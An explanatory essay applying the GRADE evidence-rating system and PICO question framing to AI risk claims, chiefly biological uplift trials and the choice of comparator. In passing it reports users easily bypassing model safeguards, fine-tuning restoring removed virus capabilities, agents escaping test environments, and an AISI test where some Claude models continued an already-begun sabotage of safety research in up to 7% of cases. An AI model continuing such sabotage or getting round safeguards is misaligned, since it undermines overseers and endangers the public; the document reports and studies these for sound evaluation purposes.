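# Framing AI risk questions in PICO form and choosing the comparator

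## What a PICO question is and what GRADE does with it

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. A working group of medical researchers began developing it in 2000, and more than 100 organisations now endorse it, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. Panels that write treatment guidelines use it to decide how far they can trust the available studies. Each GRADE rating applies to the answer to a specific question, written in a standard form called PICO, which specifies a population, an intervention, a comparator and one or more outcomes. The form comes from medicine, but it can also be used for claims about AI systems.

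Nobody can rate the certainty of the claim "this model raises the risk of biological attack" until somebody specifies the user, the version of the model, the comparison and the outcome. The user could be a trained virologist or a teenager with a laptop. The model could be the version the company sells, refusals included, or a copy with the refusals removed. The comparison could be with a world that has no chatbots or with a free model that anyone can already download. "Attack" could mean an attempt, a success or a number of deaths. Two people who make different assumptions about these details could read the same studies, agree about every one of them and still reach opposite verdicts on the claim.

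### The four parts

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), part of a seven-paper BMJ series on the essentials of GRADE, gives a short medical example. The population is patients who caught pneumonia outside hospital, and the intervention is corticosteroids. The comparator, meaning the alternative against which one measures the intervention's effect, is treatment without corticosteroids. The outcome is death. Pooled trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, a result that readers can interpret only if they know the comparator.

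Some researchers add a T for time or an S for study design to PICO. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) considers both unnecessary. Time can be included in the outcome ("mortality at one year"), the setting can be included in the population, and the person framing the question often doesn't yet know what kinds of study exist. The handbook also lists two frequent mistakes: leaving out outcomes that matter to patients, such as side effects, and failing to consider all the relevant alternatives. To illustrate the second, it describes a panel that recommends one of three anticoagulants for certain heart patients without making clear whether it prefers that drug to the other two or only to no anticoagulant. A statement that an AI model is dangerous is similarly unclear if it doesn't say what the model is being compared with.

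The claim about biological attack could be turned into this PICO question: among adults with no laboratory training, does access to the model with its safeguards on raise the share who pass a practical virology test, compared with internet search alone? The effect here is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the comparator. A claim about uplift on this test is much smaller than the claim about attacks, and the difference matters below.

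### From the question to the rating

The steps overlap in practice, but a panel using GRADE generally frames the question first, then lists the outcomes that bear on the decision and rates their importance on a nine-point scale, where 7 to 9 means critical. It does this before anyone gathers evidence. Schünemann and colleagues insist that the panel choose outcomes for their importance and not because somebody happened to measure them. An outcome that no study has measured stays in the evidence table as an empty row, which marks a gap in the research. Choosing outcomes by importance seems especially useful for AI risk, because test scores are easy to collect and biological attacks are rare. A panel that started from the available data would end up answering a question about tests.

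Next comes a systematic search for studies. For each outcome the reviewers produce an estimate of the effect and a confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. Then they rate certainty outcome by outcome, because the evidence about one may be much better than the evidence about another. (An overall rating, usually the lowest among the critical outcomes, comes after that.)

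There are four levels, and their meanings in the table follow BMJ Best Practice. The third column takes the stock phrases in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews, and rewords them to describe a model that raises a risk rather than treatments that reduce one.

| Certainty | What it means | How a finding would read |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reviewers are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate | The model raises the risk |
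| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | The model probably raises the risk |
| Low | The true effect might differ markedly from the estimate | The model may raise the risk |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs markedly from the estimate | The model's effect is very uncertain |

Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency, publication bias and indirectness. Occasionally they raise it by a level, for instance when the effect is very large or grows steadily with the dose. Siemieniuk and Guyatt concede on their BMJ Best Practice page that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently, but the system makes them show where they disagree.

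A recommendation requires a further judgement beyond the certainty rating. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of rapid antibiotics for severe infection. No randomised trial has compared giving them quickly with giving them less urgently, so the evidence is rated as low certainty, but panels would very likely still make a strong recommendation to give them quickly. Someone who reads "low certainty that this model raises the risk" as "this model is safe" has skipped the judgement that should come between the rating and the recommendation.

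### Indirectness

Of the five reasons for rating down, indirectness depends most on how the question is framed. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mismatch between the target PICO, the question the panel wants to answer, and the best evidence available. A study gives direct evidence only about the people who enrolled, the intervention and comparator they used, and the outcomes measured. Any of these can differ from the target PICO.

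Their example of a mismatched comparator comes from trials of newer antipsychotic drugs, whose manufacturers wanted to show that they were less toxic than older ones. Eight trials compared the new drug with haloperidol, an older drug, at a fixed 20 mg a day. That is well above the recommended dose, so the new drugs looked less toxic by comparison than they were. Such a trial could mislead even if its randomisation and record-keeping were flawless, because a psychiatrist wants to know how the new drug compares with haloperidol at a sensible dose. The nearest AI counterpart would be a company that tests its new model against the least safeguarded model on the internet and reports no added danger. Whether that comparator is a mismatch depends on the question the decision-maker needed answered, so the question has to be settled before the comparator is chosen.

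The intervention studied can also differ from the one in the question, particularly when it is a technology. Continuous glucose monitors for diabetes have changed so much since the late 1990s that guideline writers must either exclude studies of obsolete devices or keep them and rate the evidence as less certain. The same problem arises faster with AI, because a developer may well have replaced a model by the time a trial of it is published.

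The usual problem with outcomes is that investigators measure a surrogate in place of the outcome that matters, such as bone density instead of fractures or, in the virology question above, a pass mark instead of an attack. A reviewer who wants to draw conclusions about attacks should name attacks as the outcome, infer what the test scores suggest about them, and rate down the certainty of the evidence for that inference, by two levels if the link between scores and attacks is weak.

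A mismatch lowers certainty only when it is likely to change the size of the effect. In medicine, Guyatt and colleagues rate that likelihood as low for differences in population, intermediate for interventions, substantial for comparators where an effective treatment already exists, and high for surrogate outcomes. The low rating for population probably does not carry over to AI. Population differences seldom matter much in medicine because a drug's relative effect tends to be similar across kinds of patient. An AI model might help novices a great deal and experts hardly at all, or the reverse, so a trial on students may be poor evidence about professionals.

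### Differences, ratios and the word "absolute"

Suppose that 2% of untreated patients die and 1% of treated patients do. The risk ratio is the treated rate divided by the untreated rate, 1% / 2% = 0.5. The risk difference is the treated rate minus the untreated rate, 1% − 2% = −1 percentage point. Guyatt and colleagues point out that a ratio of 0.5 also describes a fall from 40% to 20%, where the reduction in risk is 20 times as large in percentage points. Patients care about the risk difference, so GRADE users generally rate their certainty in it.

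They get it by applying the ratio to a baseline risk:

risk difference = baseline risk × (risk ratio − 1)

With a baseline risk of 2% and a relative risk of 0.5, the absolute effect is 2% × (0.5 − 1) = −1 percentage point. Guyatt, Yao and colleagues (2025) add that the baseline risk should come from studies representative of the target population. For a rare catastrophe, estimating the baseline risk is the hard part. A government can learn very little from a finding that a model doubles the risk until it has some idea of what the risk was before.

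GRADE users call the risk difference an absolute effect, but writers on AI policy use "absolute risk" for the whole level of risk. If a harmful event has a 1% chance without a model and a 2% chance with it, GRADE's absolute effect is 1 percentage point, while the policy writer's absolute risk is 2%. "Total risk" is a less ambiguous name for the 2%. The 1-point difference is one version of marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a stated comparator. Readers who confuse the two meanings can be wrong by a large factor, and the factor grows as the model's added risk gets smaller relative to the existing risk.

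Uplift can also be stated in relative or absolute terms. The same trial result may be described as a doubling or as a rise of one point, and the doubling sounds more impressive.

### What has changed since 2011

Much of the older advice still holds. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2011) told panels in *GRADE guidelines* to specify every important outcome, with or without evidence for it, and to rate importance both before and after gathering the evidence. But the meaning of certainty has changed. In evidence reviews, it used to mean confidence that the estimate lay close to the true effect, and the definitions in the table above still resemble that definition. Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues recount in *GRADE Certainty Ratings* that the working group redefined it in 2017 as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range.

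In the pneumonia trials, the estimate was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the panel asks whether corticosteroids prevent any deaths at all, the whole interval is on one side of zero, so there is no reason to rate down for imprecision. If the panel decides that only a reduction of at least 10 per 1,000 is important, the interval includes the threshold and certainty drops. With a threshold of 5, certainty goes back up. The rating therefore depends partly on a value judgement about how big an effect has to be to matter, and Guyatt and colleagues say that the values should be those of the patients or the public. Anyone framing an AI risk question this way has the awkward task of stating how large an increase in risk would matter.

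Some smaller parts of the guidance have changed too. The 2011 advice was to keep the people, interventions and outcomes similar enough that a similar effect was plausible throughout. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt and colleagues say that reviewers should usually ask broad questions and write down beforehand why effects might differ between groups. They also use "indirectness" more narrowly. Earlier guidance included indirect comparisons, which infer how A compares with B from separate trials of each against C. Core GRADE leaves these out and covers only one intervention against one comparator. But a reader on AI risk may well meet an indirect comparison, such as one between two models that different teams each tested against internet search. Cochrane's *Evaluating indirectness when rating certainty of evidence using GRADE* still lists indirect comparisons as a source of indirectness.

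Core GRADE is an independent proposal by a group of GRADE methodologists, without the working group's formal endorsement. The official source is the online GRADE Book, which will fully replace the 2013 Handbook by the end of 2026, according to GRADEpro's *GRADE Book* page. Core GRADE and the Book agree on thresholds. Cochrane (2025) described the Book as bringing "major changes in GRADE methodology based on decision thresholds".

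### When the intervention is an exposure

PICO suits interventions that somebody decides to give. For exposures that nobody prescribes, such as pollution, noise and workplace chemicals, researchers replace the I with an E for exposure, making PECO. The comparator is again difficult to choose, because there may be no unexposed group. In *The Navigation Guide*, Johnson, Sutton and colleagues (2014) reviewed evidence on the industrial chemical PFOA and fetal growth, comparing people with higher exposure to people with lower exposure.

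*Identifying the PECO*, by Morgan, Whaley and colleagues, describes five ways to set the comparator, using noise and hearing loss as the example. When little is known, reviewers can look at how each additional 10 decibels affects hearing. They can compare the most exposed people in the available studies with the least exposed, or a group such as commercial pilots with people in quieter jobs. If earlier research has found a harmful level, say 80 decibels, they can compare people exposed above and below it. They can also compare today's noise with the level that could be achieved by a measure such as a road surface that cuts noise by 20 decibels.

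A publicly released AI system is in some respects such an exposure. If a model makes an attack easier, the victims did not choose the model and may never have used it. Use also varies widely between people and countries, and once a system is everywhere, light users may be the closest a researcher can get to an unexposed group. In other respects the system is an intervention, because a company decides to release it and a trial organiser can randomly assign half the participants to use it. A question about granting access therefore fits PICO, while a question about how widespread use affects a population fits PECO. Evidence on the PECO question will mostly be observational and start at low certainty.

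The fifth comparison, between present exposure and what a feasible measure could achieve, may be the most useful for a regulator, since regulators can require a safeguard much more easily than they can remove AI from the world. But Morgan and colleagues warn that comparing exposure levels gives only indirect evidence about the measure itself. For example, knowing that people exposed to less noise hear better does not establish the effect of the new road surface.

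## Naming the decision, the people and the AI system

A PICO question about AI should start from a decision that somebody has to make. Schünemann and colleagues want every recommendation to answer a question "that leads to an action", such as whether doctors should treat influenza with oseltamivir or with no antiviral. The question "Is AI a biosecurity risk?" leads to no particular action, so it doesn't help a reviewer choose whom to study or which system to test.

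Suppose a company is deciding whether to sell access to a trained model through a website or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model. If it sells access, the system in question is the model with its safeguards on. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download and alter the model, so the system in question includes whatever users could turn it into. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Other researchers then trained the model further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. A test of Evo 2 as released would have missed this ability.

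| Decision | AI system to describe | People to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model through a website | The version on sale, safeguards on | Likely customers, and anyone they could harm |
| Publish the weights | Any version users could make from it | Anyone able to run it, and anyone they could harm |
| Add a safeguard | The safeguard, on a named model | Users it should stop and users it might hinder |
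| Pass a law | The class of models the law would cover | The residents whom the law should protect |
| Inform a scientific assessment | Several systems, each reported separately | Several groups, each reported separately |

Unlike the others, a scientific assessment may serve several decisions at once. Independent reviewers in medicine can restrict themselves to studies that fit their question, as Guyatt and colleagues note, whereas guideline panels must answer urgent questions with whatever evidence exists. A company with a launch date is in the panel's position and will often have to rely on indirect evidence, which gives it more reason to write the question down first.

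### Three meanings of "population"

In medicine the person who takes the drug is usually the person who recovers or suffers the side effects. When somebody misuses an AI model, the harm mostly falls on other people. The population can therefore be the users, the potential victims or a whole society:

- Among adults with no laboratory training, does access to the model raise the share who pass a practical virology test?
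- Among a city's residents, does the model's release raise the yearly risk of dying in a deliberate outbreak?
- In a country as a whole, does widespread use change how many deliberate outbreaks occur, or how fast laboratories produce vaccines against them?

A model could double the pass rate on the test and leave the residents' risk where it was, perhaps because nobody who passes wants to hurt anyone. The opposite can happen too. Roughly,

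expected successful attacks = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

If 50 people make an attempt in a decade and 1% succeed, the expected number of successes is 0.5. A model that doubles the success rate raises that number to 1. A model that improves nobody's skill but persuades another 50 people to try also raises it to 1, and a trial that measures users' skill would not detect the extra attempts. A regulator who answers to residents should therefore name the residents as the population and treat trials on users as indirect evidence about residents.

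Uplift also depends on who uses the model. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to put the information to use. Insiders, who already have authorised access to a laboratory, can get around many of the usual checks, so safeguards on the model matter less for them. States may gain less in relative terms but more in absolute terms. In an invented example, a model raises a lone actor's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% and a state programme's from 40% to 50%. The lone actor's chance quadruples but rises by only 0.3 percentage points, while the state's rises by a quarter, or 10 points. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each relevant group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) likewise treats uplift to groups and institutions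 as needing its own study.

Even "novice" needs a definition. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used the word for people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Of their 57 participants, 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python, and some had evaluated language models before. The results may not carry over to people who are new to both biology and AI.

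### Novices or experts?

Trials of biological uplift have mostly recruited novices, and critics think this is the wrong group. Their main argument is that a better model should help experts first, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. By the time novices succeed, experts may have had dangerous help for a long while, so a company that waits until then to tighten its safeguards will act too late. Critics also point to past attackers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States.

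The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass murder if given the means. A country of 100 million people with 100,000 trained biologists would then contain about 100 willing novices and 0.1 willing biologists. For biologists to account for as much of the risk, each would have to be 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is quite possible if novices almost always fail, but it becomes less likely as models improve. The calculation assumes that willing people are spread evenly across professions and act alone, and Aum Shinrikyo is a counterexample to both assumptions.

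Experts also seem to have room to improve, at least on test questions. Chan and colleagues report that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory troubleshooting, virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities and the leading model scored 43.8%.

There is little direct evidence on whether experts or novices gain more from using AI models. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In virology trials that Anthropic ran for its Claude Mythos Preview system card, the report that accompanies the model, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy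 on digital biology tasks rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The three studies used different models and tasks, so we can't rank the gains by comparing their results. OpenAI's trial compared experts and students directly, but the difference between their gains could be due to chance.

One practical reason for the emphasis on novices is that an organiser can recruit a hundred of them and split them at random into fairly similar groups. Experts are harder to match, since a postdoc with three years at the bench and a professor with twenty both count as experts but have little else in common. One remedy is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the model and a matched task without it, in random order, so that each expert's results are compared with their own. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with ten of their novices, who alternated between working with models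 and without.

The choice of whom to test should depend on the decision. A company that wants an early warning has good reason to test experts, although the claim that experts gain first is based more on reasoning than on data. For a decision about free public access, novices are hard to leave out because there are so many of them. The group in between may deserve more attention than it gets. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

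### Specifying the AI system

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains a one-sentence template for a well-scoped claim. The template adds the study period and the limits on generalising to the PICO elements: the population and task, the kind of AI access participants received, the alternative, and the estimated change in a human outcome. A claim that does not fit the template usually goes further than its evidence. The kind of AI access is the hardest part to specify, because "access to Claude" or "access to ChatGPT" can describe very different things.

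**Version and date.** Zhang and colleagues let participants choose from several models. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and 11% of participants used it. The researchers found no significant effect on the results, but strictly speaking they tested a changing set of models from 2025. The trial guidelines recommend fixing the version for the whole study. A question about the tools attackers would really use might reasonably allow the set to change, provided the wording makes this explicit.

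**Safeguards.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic found that the earlier Fable 5 performed about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8, on cybersecurity tasks because the safeguards detected this work and passed it to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development. The answer to a question about "Claude 5" and hacking therefore depends on which form is meant. Stating that safeguards were on also doesn't show that they were hard to bypass. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants who used models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards.

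**Tools.** Software that lets a model plan, search and run other programs can make it more capable, and Chan and colleagues report that it can also lead the model to give help it would otherwise refuse. In one set of laboratory checks, a small OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote scripts that directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA correctly, whereas without the robot it could only have given instructions.

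Participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 people, had four hours of training with the models. Their use then ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The group's average result therefore reflects the effect of offering the model, and someone who used it heavily may have gained much more.

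Medicine has the same problem with patients who don't take their treatment. Guyatt and colleagues describe a trial of colonoscopy screening in which many of the people invited never came. The invitation cut the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. A policy maker considering a screening programme needs to know this effect. A patient considering a colonoscopy needs to know the effect of having one, which an analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated as a 45% cut in risk, or about 6 cases per 1,000.

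If access affects only those who use the model, and nobody in the other group gets hold of it,

effect of access = share who use the model × effect among those users

If offering participants a model raises the average pass rate by 10 points and half of them used it, the effect among users is 20 points. A government deciding whether to allow a release might want the 10-point figure, because many people will ignore the model. Somebody worried about one determined attacker wants the 20-point figure, or a higher one. Comparing heavy users with everyone else would be the wrong way to get the larger figure, because heavy users may be keener or more skilled to begin with.

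### How broad the question may be

A question about "large language models" in general may be too broad. Under GRADE, a question's breadth is suitable if a similar size of effect is plausible across all the people and interventions it includes. Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with antiplatelet drugs, which help stop blood from clotting. A panel could ask about a narrow range of aspirin doses or all antiplatelet drugs, and about people who have had a minor stroke or anyone with diseased blood vessels. If the drugs work better after a heart attack than in people with narrowed leg arteries, a single pooled estimate will be wrong for at least one of those groups.

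"Large language models" is too broad a description of the AI system. A pharmacologist can argue that two drugs should work about equally well because they act on the body in the same way, but two language models trained by the same method may differ enormously in what they can do. The effect of using a model also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that access to models raised novices' scores from 5% to 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10% to 41% on a test about human pathogens. On a long virology design task, novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which probably left less for the models to add. Averaging the three results would hide these differences between tasks.

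Core GRADE advises reviewers to start with a broad question and state in advance which differences might matter, so they need not write a separate question for every product. For AI, these differences would probably include the model's capability, its safeguards and the user's expertise. According to *Core GRADE 3* (2025), an apparent difference between subgroups is more credible if it appears within a single trial, if a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation, and if the reviewers predicted its direction as one of a small number of hypotheses. Reviewers who find a difference credible then write a separate evidence summary for each subgroup. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that detecting such a difference takes roughly four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect. Most AI trials are small, so their failure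 to find a difference between subgroups is weak evidence that none exists.

Groups may need separate questions even when the risk ratio is the same for both. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause serious bleeding. The case for taking it is much stronger for people at high risk of stroke. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) therefore has reviewers consider both relative and absolute effects when they refine a question. One characteristic can influence both. A reader pointed out on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page that unvaccinated people may both start at higher risk and respond better to treatment. Expertise could work the same way for AI. Experts start with a higher chance of success, and a model may also multiply that chance by a different amount than for non-experts.

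A question can also be too narrow if it names a specific model, because developers replace models quickly. It is often better to define the intervention by its properties, for instance "models that match or exceed virologists on a named test, with safeguards removed". A reviewer can then judge whether next year's model fits the definition.

### When no human is using the model

If a model carries out a task by itself, there is nobody to uplift, and the usual population disappears.

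Trials on human users are a poor guide to what models can do alone. Zhang and colleagues also tested models working alone, and on a molecular biology test the models scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, models alone scored 61% and novices with models scored 42%. The novices evidently did not use the models to their full ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, novices with models did better, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model alone. Finding little uplift among novices therefore does not show that a model could do little by itself. However, these were written and computer-based tasks, and high scores on them do not by themselves show that an unsupervised model could cause harm.

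The trial guidelines cover only experiments that randomise people, so questions about an autonomous model require adapting the PICO form. The simplest adaptation is to make the population the people or organisations that the model could affect. For example, among companies that let an AI agent manage their computer systems, does giving the agent unrestricted internet access raise the yearly rate of serious security breaches? The intervention must then include the model's skill, its permissions and tools, and whoever monitors it. There is no user's skill to specify.

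A developer deciding how to contain its own agents could instead treat each agent run as a member of the population. It could ask how often the agent leaves its test environment in 10,000 runs on internal coding tasks, with and without a new monitor. The developer can randomly assign runs to the monitor and repeat them easily, which is impossible with companies or cities. But escaping a test environment is a surrogate for harm, so the result would be indirect evidence about harm. The comparator is hard to define for some scenarios, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

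Many cases are mixed. For example, a person may give an agent a one-line instruction and leave it to do the rest. The question should still include the person's intentions and resources, but their training in biology may hardly matter.

### Rewriting a bad question

Take the question *Do large language models make bioterrorism more likely?* Suppose the person asking it works for a company that has to decide whether to publish the weights of a model, here called M. The question becomes:

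*Would publishing the weights of M make bioterrorism more likely?*

This identifies the system and rules out a test with the company's safeguards on, since anyone who downloads M can try to remove them. It still covers everyone from teenagers to governments, and nobody would expect M to help them all equally. The company decides to write one question for organised groups and another for biology graduates working alone. The question for graduates is:

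*Among biology graduates with no virology experience, would publishing the weights of M increase the number who carry out a biological attack?*

No trial can measure attacks, so the company keeps this as its target question and writes a narrower one for a study. It now has to describe M as a capable graduate might use it, and it has to choose between the effect of access and the effect of use. It chooses use, because its concern is a determined person:

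*Among biology graduates with no virology experience, does regular use of M, with refusals removed, web search attached and 20 hours of practice beforehand, raise the share who complete a harmless stand-in for virus production within eight weeks?*

Somebody could recruit participants and set up the model from that description, but they could not yet run the trial, because the question leaves out what the other graduates would use. M might look dangerous compared with textbooks alone, but make no difference compared with the best model already free to download.

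## The possible comparators and the question each one answers

Suppose the company deciding whether to publish M tests biology graduates under four conditions. With only textbooks and their own memory, 2% of them complete the harmless stand-in for virus production. With internet search 5% succeed, with the company's previous model 8%, and with M 9%. The figures are hypothetical, but they show how much depends on the comparator:

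| Comparator | Success with comparator | Success with M | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2% | 9% | 7 points | 4.5 |
| Internet search | 5% | 9% | 4 points | 1.8 |
| Previous model | 8% | 9% | 1 point | 1.125 |

A journalist could truthfully write that M makes success four and a half times as likely, and the company could reply, also truthfully, that M adds one percentage point, because each is measuring the same 9% against a different comparator. The differences between neighbouring conditions add up (3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points) and the ratios multiply (2.5 × 1.6 × 1.125 = 4.5), so a team that publishes all four success rates lets readers make whichever comparison they need.

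The comparator also affects how many people a trial needs. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. By those standards, the company would need about 160 graduates per group to detect a difference between 2% and 9%, about 630 for 5% and 9%, and about 12,000 for 8% and 9%. A trial with 100 people per group would almost certainly find no significant difference between M and the previous model, even though M is slightly more dangerous.

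The no-tool and internet-search comparators are pre-AI, meaning they represent a world without modern AI systems. A post-AI comparator represents the world as it is, including the most capable or least safeguarded models already available. The previous model is part of that world only if people could already use it.

### What medical researchers learned

Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009), in *The selection and design of control conditions for randomized controlled trials*, warned that a trial's results can depend as much on the comparator as on the treatment. A placebo looks like the treatment but lacks its active ingredient, so a trial against a placebo shows whether the ingredient has an effect. An active comparator is another treatment, so a trial against one shows whether patients do better on the new treatment than on the old one. A drug can work better than a placebo and still be worse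 than the drug doctors already prescribe.

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health convened a panel on comparators for trials of behavioural treatments. The panel's report, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019), sorts comparators by purpose. Researchers use no treatment or a waiting list to find out whether a treatment works at all. They use routine care or a rival treatment to find out how well it works compared with a realistic alternative. They use placebos or versions of the treatment with one component removed to find out why it works.

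The panel calls a comparator "formidable" if it does a lot of good by itself. A waiting list isn't formidable, and critics complained that trials against waiting lists showed only that therapy was better than nothing. But Freedland and colleagues think the best comparator is the one that serves the trial's main purpose, even if it is weak. They reject the idea that a more formidable comparator always makes a trial more rigorous.

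A weak comparator makes a treatment's benefit look larger, which helps its makers. With AI risk the incentive is reversed, because a company that wants to show a small added risk gains from a strong comparator. The excessive doses of haloperidol in the antipsychotic trials likewise made the added risk look smaller. A campaigner who wants to show a large risk gains from a weak comparator, such as no tool at all. Writing down the comparator before anyone sees results reduces this temptation.

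Placebos could be useful in AI trials too. Participants who know they have an AI model may try harder than those who know they don't, and researchers would mistake the extra effort for an effect of the model. Researchers could instead give the other group a much weaker model behind an identical screen, much as medical researchers use sham biofeedback equipment that most participants can't tell from the real thing. Researchers can also remove one component, for example by giving both groups M but only one group web search. This comparison shows where the uplift comes from but does little to help the company decide whether to release M.

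### No tool at all

A comparison with no tool estimates everything a person gains from the model, including help they could have found elsewhere. In the example, 3 of the 7 points come from information that graduates could have found with a search engine. To run this comparison, the organisers put participants in a room with paper and textbooks and take away their phones.

Few real decisions call for a textbooks-only comparator, because few people who could use M lack internet access. It can still serve as a cheap first screen. If M doesn't help people more than textbooks do, it probably won't help them more than the internet does either, and the company can skip a bigger trial. But a large gain over textbooks, even a risk ratio of 4.5, doesn't establish that M adds anything to what a search engine provides, so the company should run another trial rather than publicize the result.

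### Internet search without AI

Internet search is the natural comparator for asking whether AI has changed what people can do. It suits a government considering rules for a whole class of models, since such rules could in principle affect access to all of them. It also suits the first model of its kind, which has no AI alternative.

The organisers let one group search the web but not use AI. This has become hard to arrange because so many people now use chatbots daily. *GRADE concept 4* (2023) describes the same problem in medicine, where patients in the comparator group sometimes receive part or all of the treatment under study. If half the internet group in the example secretly used the company's previous model, the group's success rate would rise from 5% to 6.5%, and M's apparent effect would fall from 4 percentage points to 2.5.

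A perfectly run trial can also mislead. It might show that M adds 4 points over search alone when everyone who would consider using M already has a similar model. The 4 points would then measure what AI as a whole has added over search engines, and would greatly exaggerate how much withholding M could prevent.

### The tools of a fixed past year

Researchers can fix the comparator to the tools of a particular year instead of excluding AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of judging a current model against the models available in 2023. Researchers also need to list the tools, because "2023" could mean that year's search engines alone, which would be a pre-AI comparator, or its chatbots as well.

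A comparator fixed at the tools of one year stays the same while models improve. Suppose graduates with the tools of 2023 would succeed 6% of the time. With M they would succeed 9% of the time, so M adds 3 percentage points. If the company's next two models reach 10% and 11%, they add 4 and 5 points over the tools of 2023, but each adds only 1 point over the model before it. A regulator who wants to know whether risk has grown over several releases should therefore prefer the fixed year.

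This comparator gets harder to set up as time passes. Search engines change their results and developers retire old models, so researchers can't give today's participants the internet as it was in 2023. They can keep copies of models whose weights are public, or reuse the results of a trial from that time. Reusing old results means that participants weren't randomly assigned to the old and new groups, so the groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with AI. If today's participants also have better laboratory kits and clearer published protocols than those of 2023, the measured effect of the model will include the effect of these improvements.

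### The developer's previous model

A comparison with the previous model estimates what changes when a developer replaces one version with the next. It suits decisions about updates, such as whether the old model's safeguards are still strong enough for the new one. It is also one of the easiest comparisons to set up, because the developer can run the same tests on both models.

Outside evaluators such as the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, also make such comparisons. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Both models had ten attempts and the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Models got further when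 AISI let them use more tokens, so a newer model with a higher limit might have looked better simply because it had longer to try.

The choice of outcome affects this comparison considerably. Mythos Preview completed 6 more steps on average, or about 1.4 times as many. It took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The risk difference for a full takeover is therefore 30 percentage points, but the risk ratio is undefined because the comparator's risk is zero. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result is indirect evidence about attacks on well-defended companies.

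The previous model may be only weeks old. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 about a month earlier. With only ten attempts each, that rise could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who uses "Mythos Preview" as a comparator needs to state which version they mean.

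Evaluators can compare models' behaviour as well as their capabilities. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports tests of four Claude models acting as research assistants inside an AI company in 297 scenarios. None sabotaged the research unprompted. AISI then gave each model a record of work in which an AI had already begun a sabotage attempt, and checked whether the model would continue it. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

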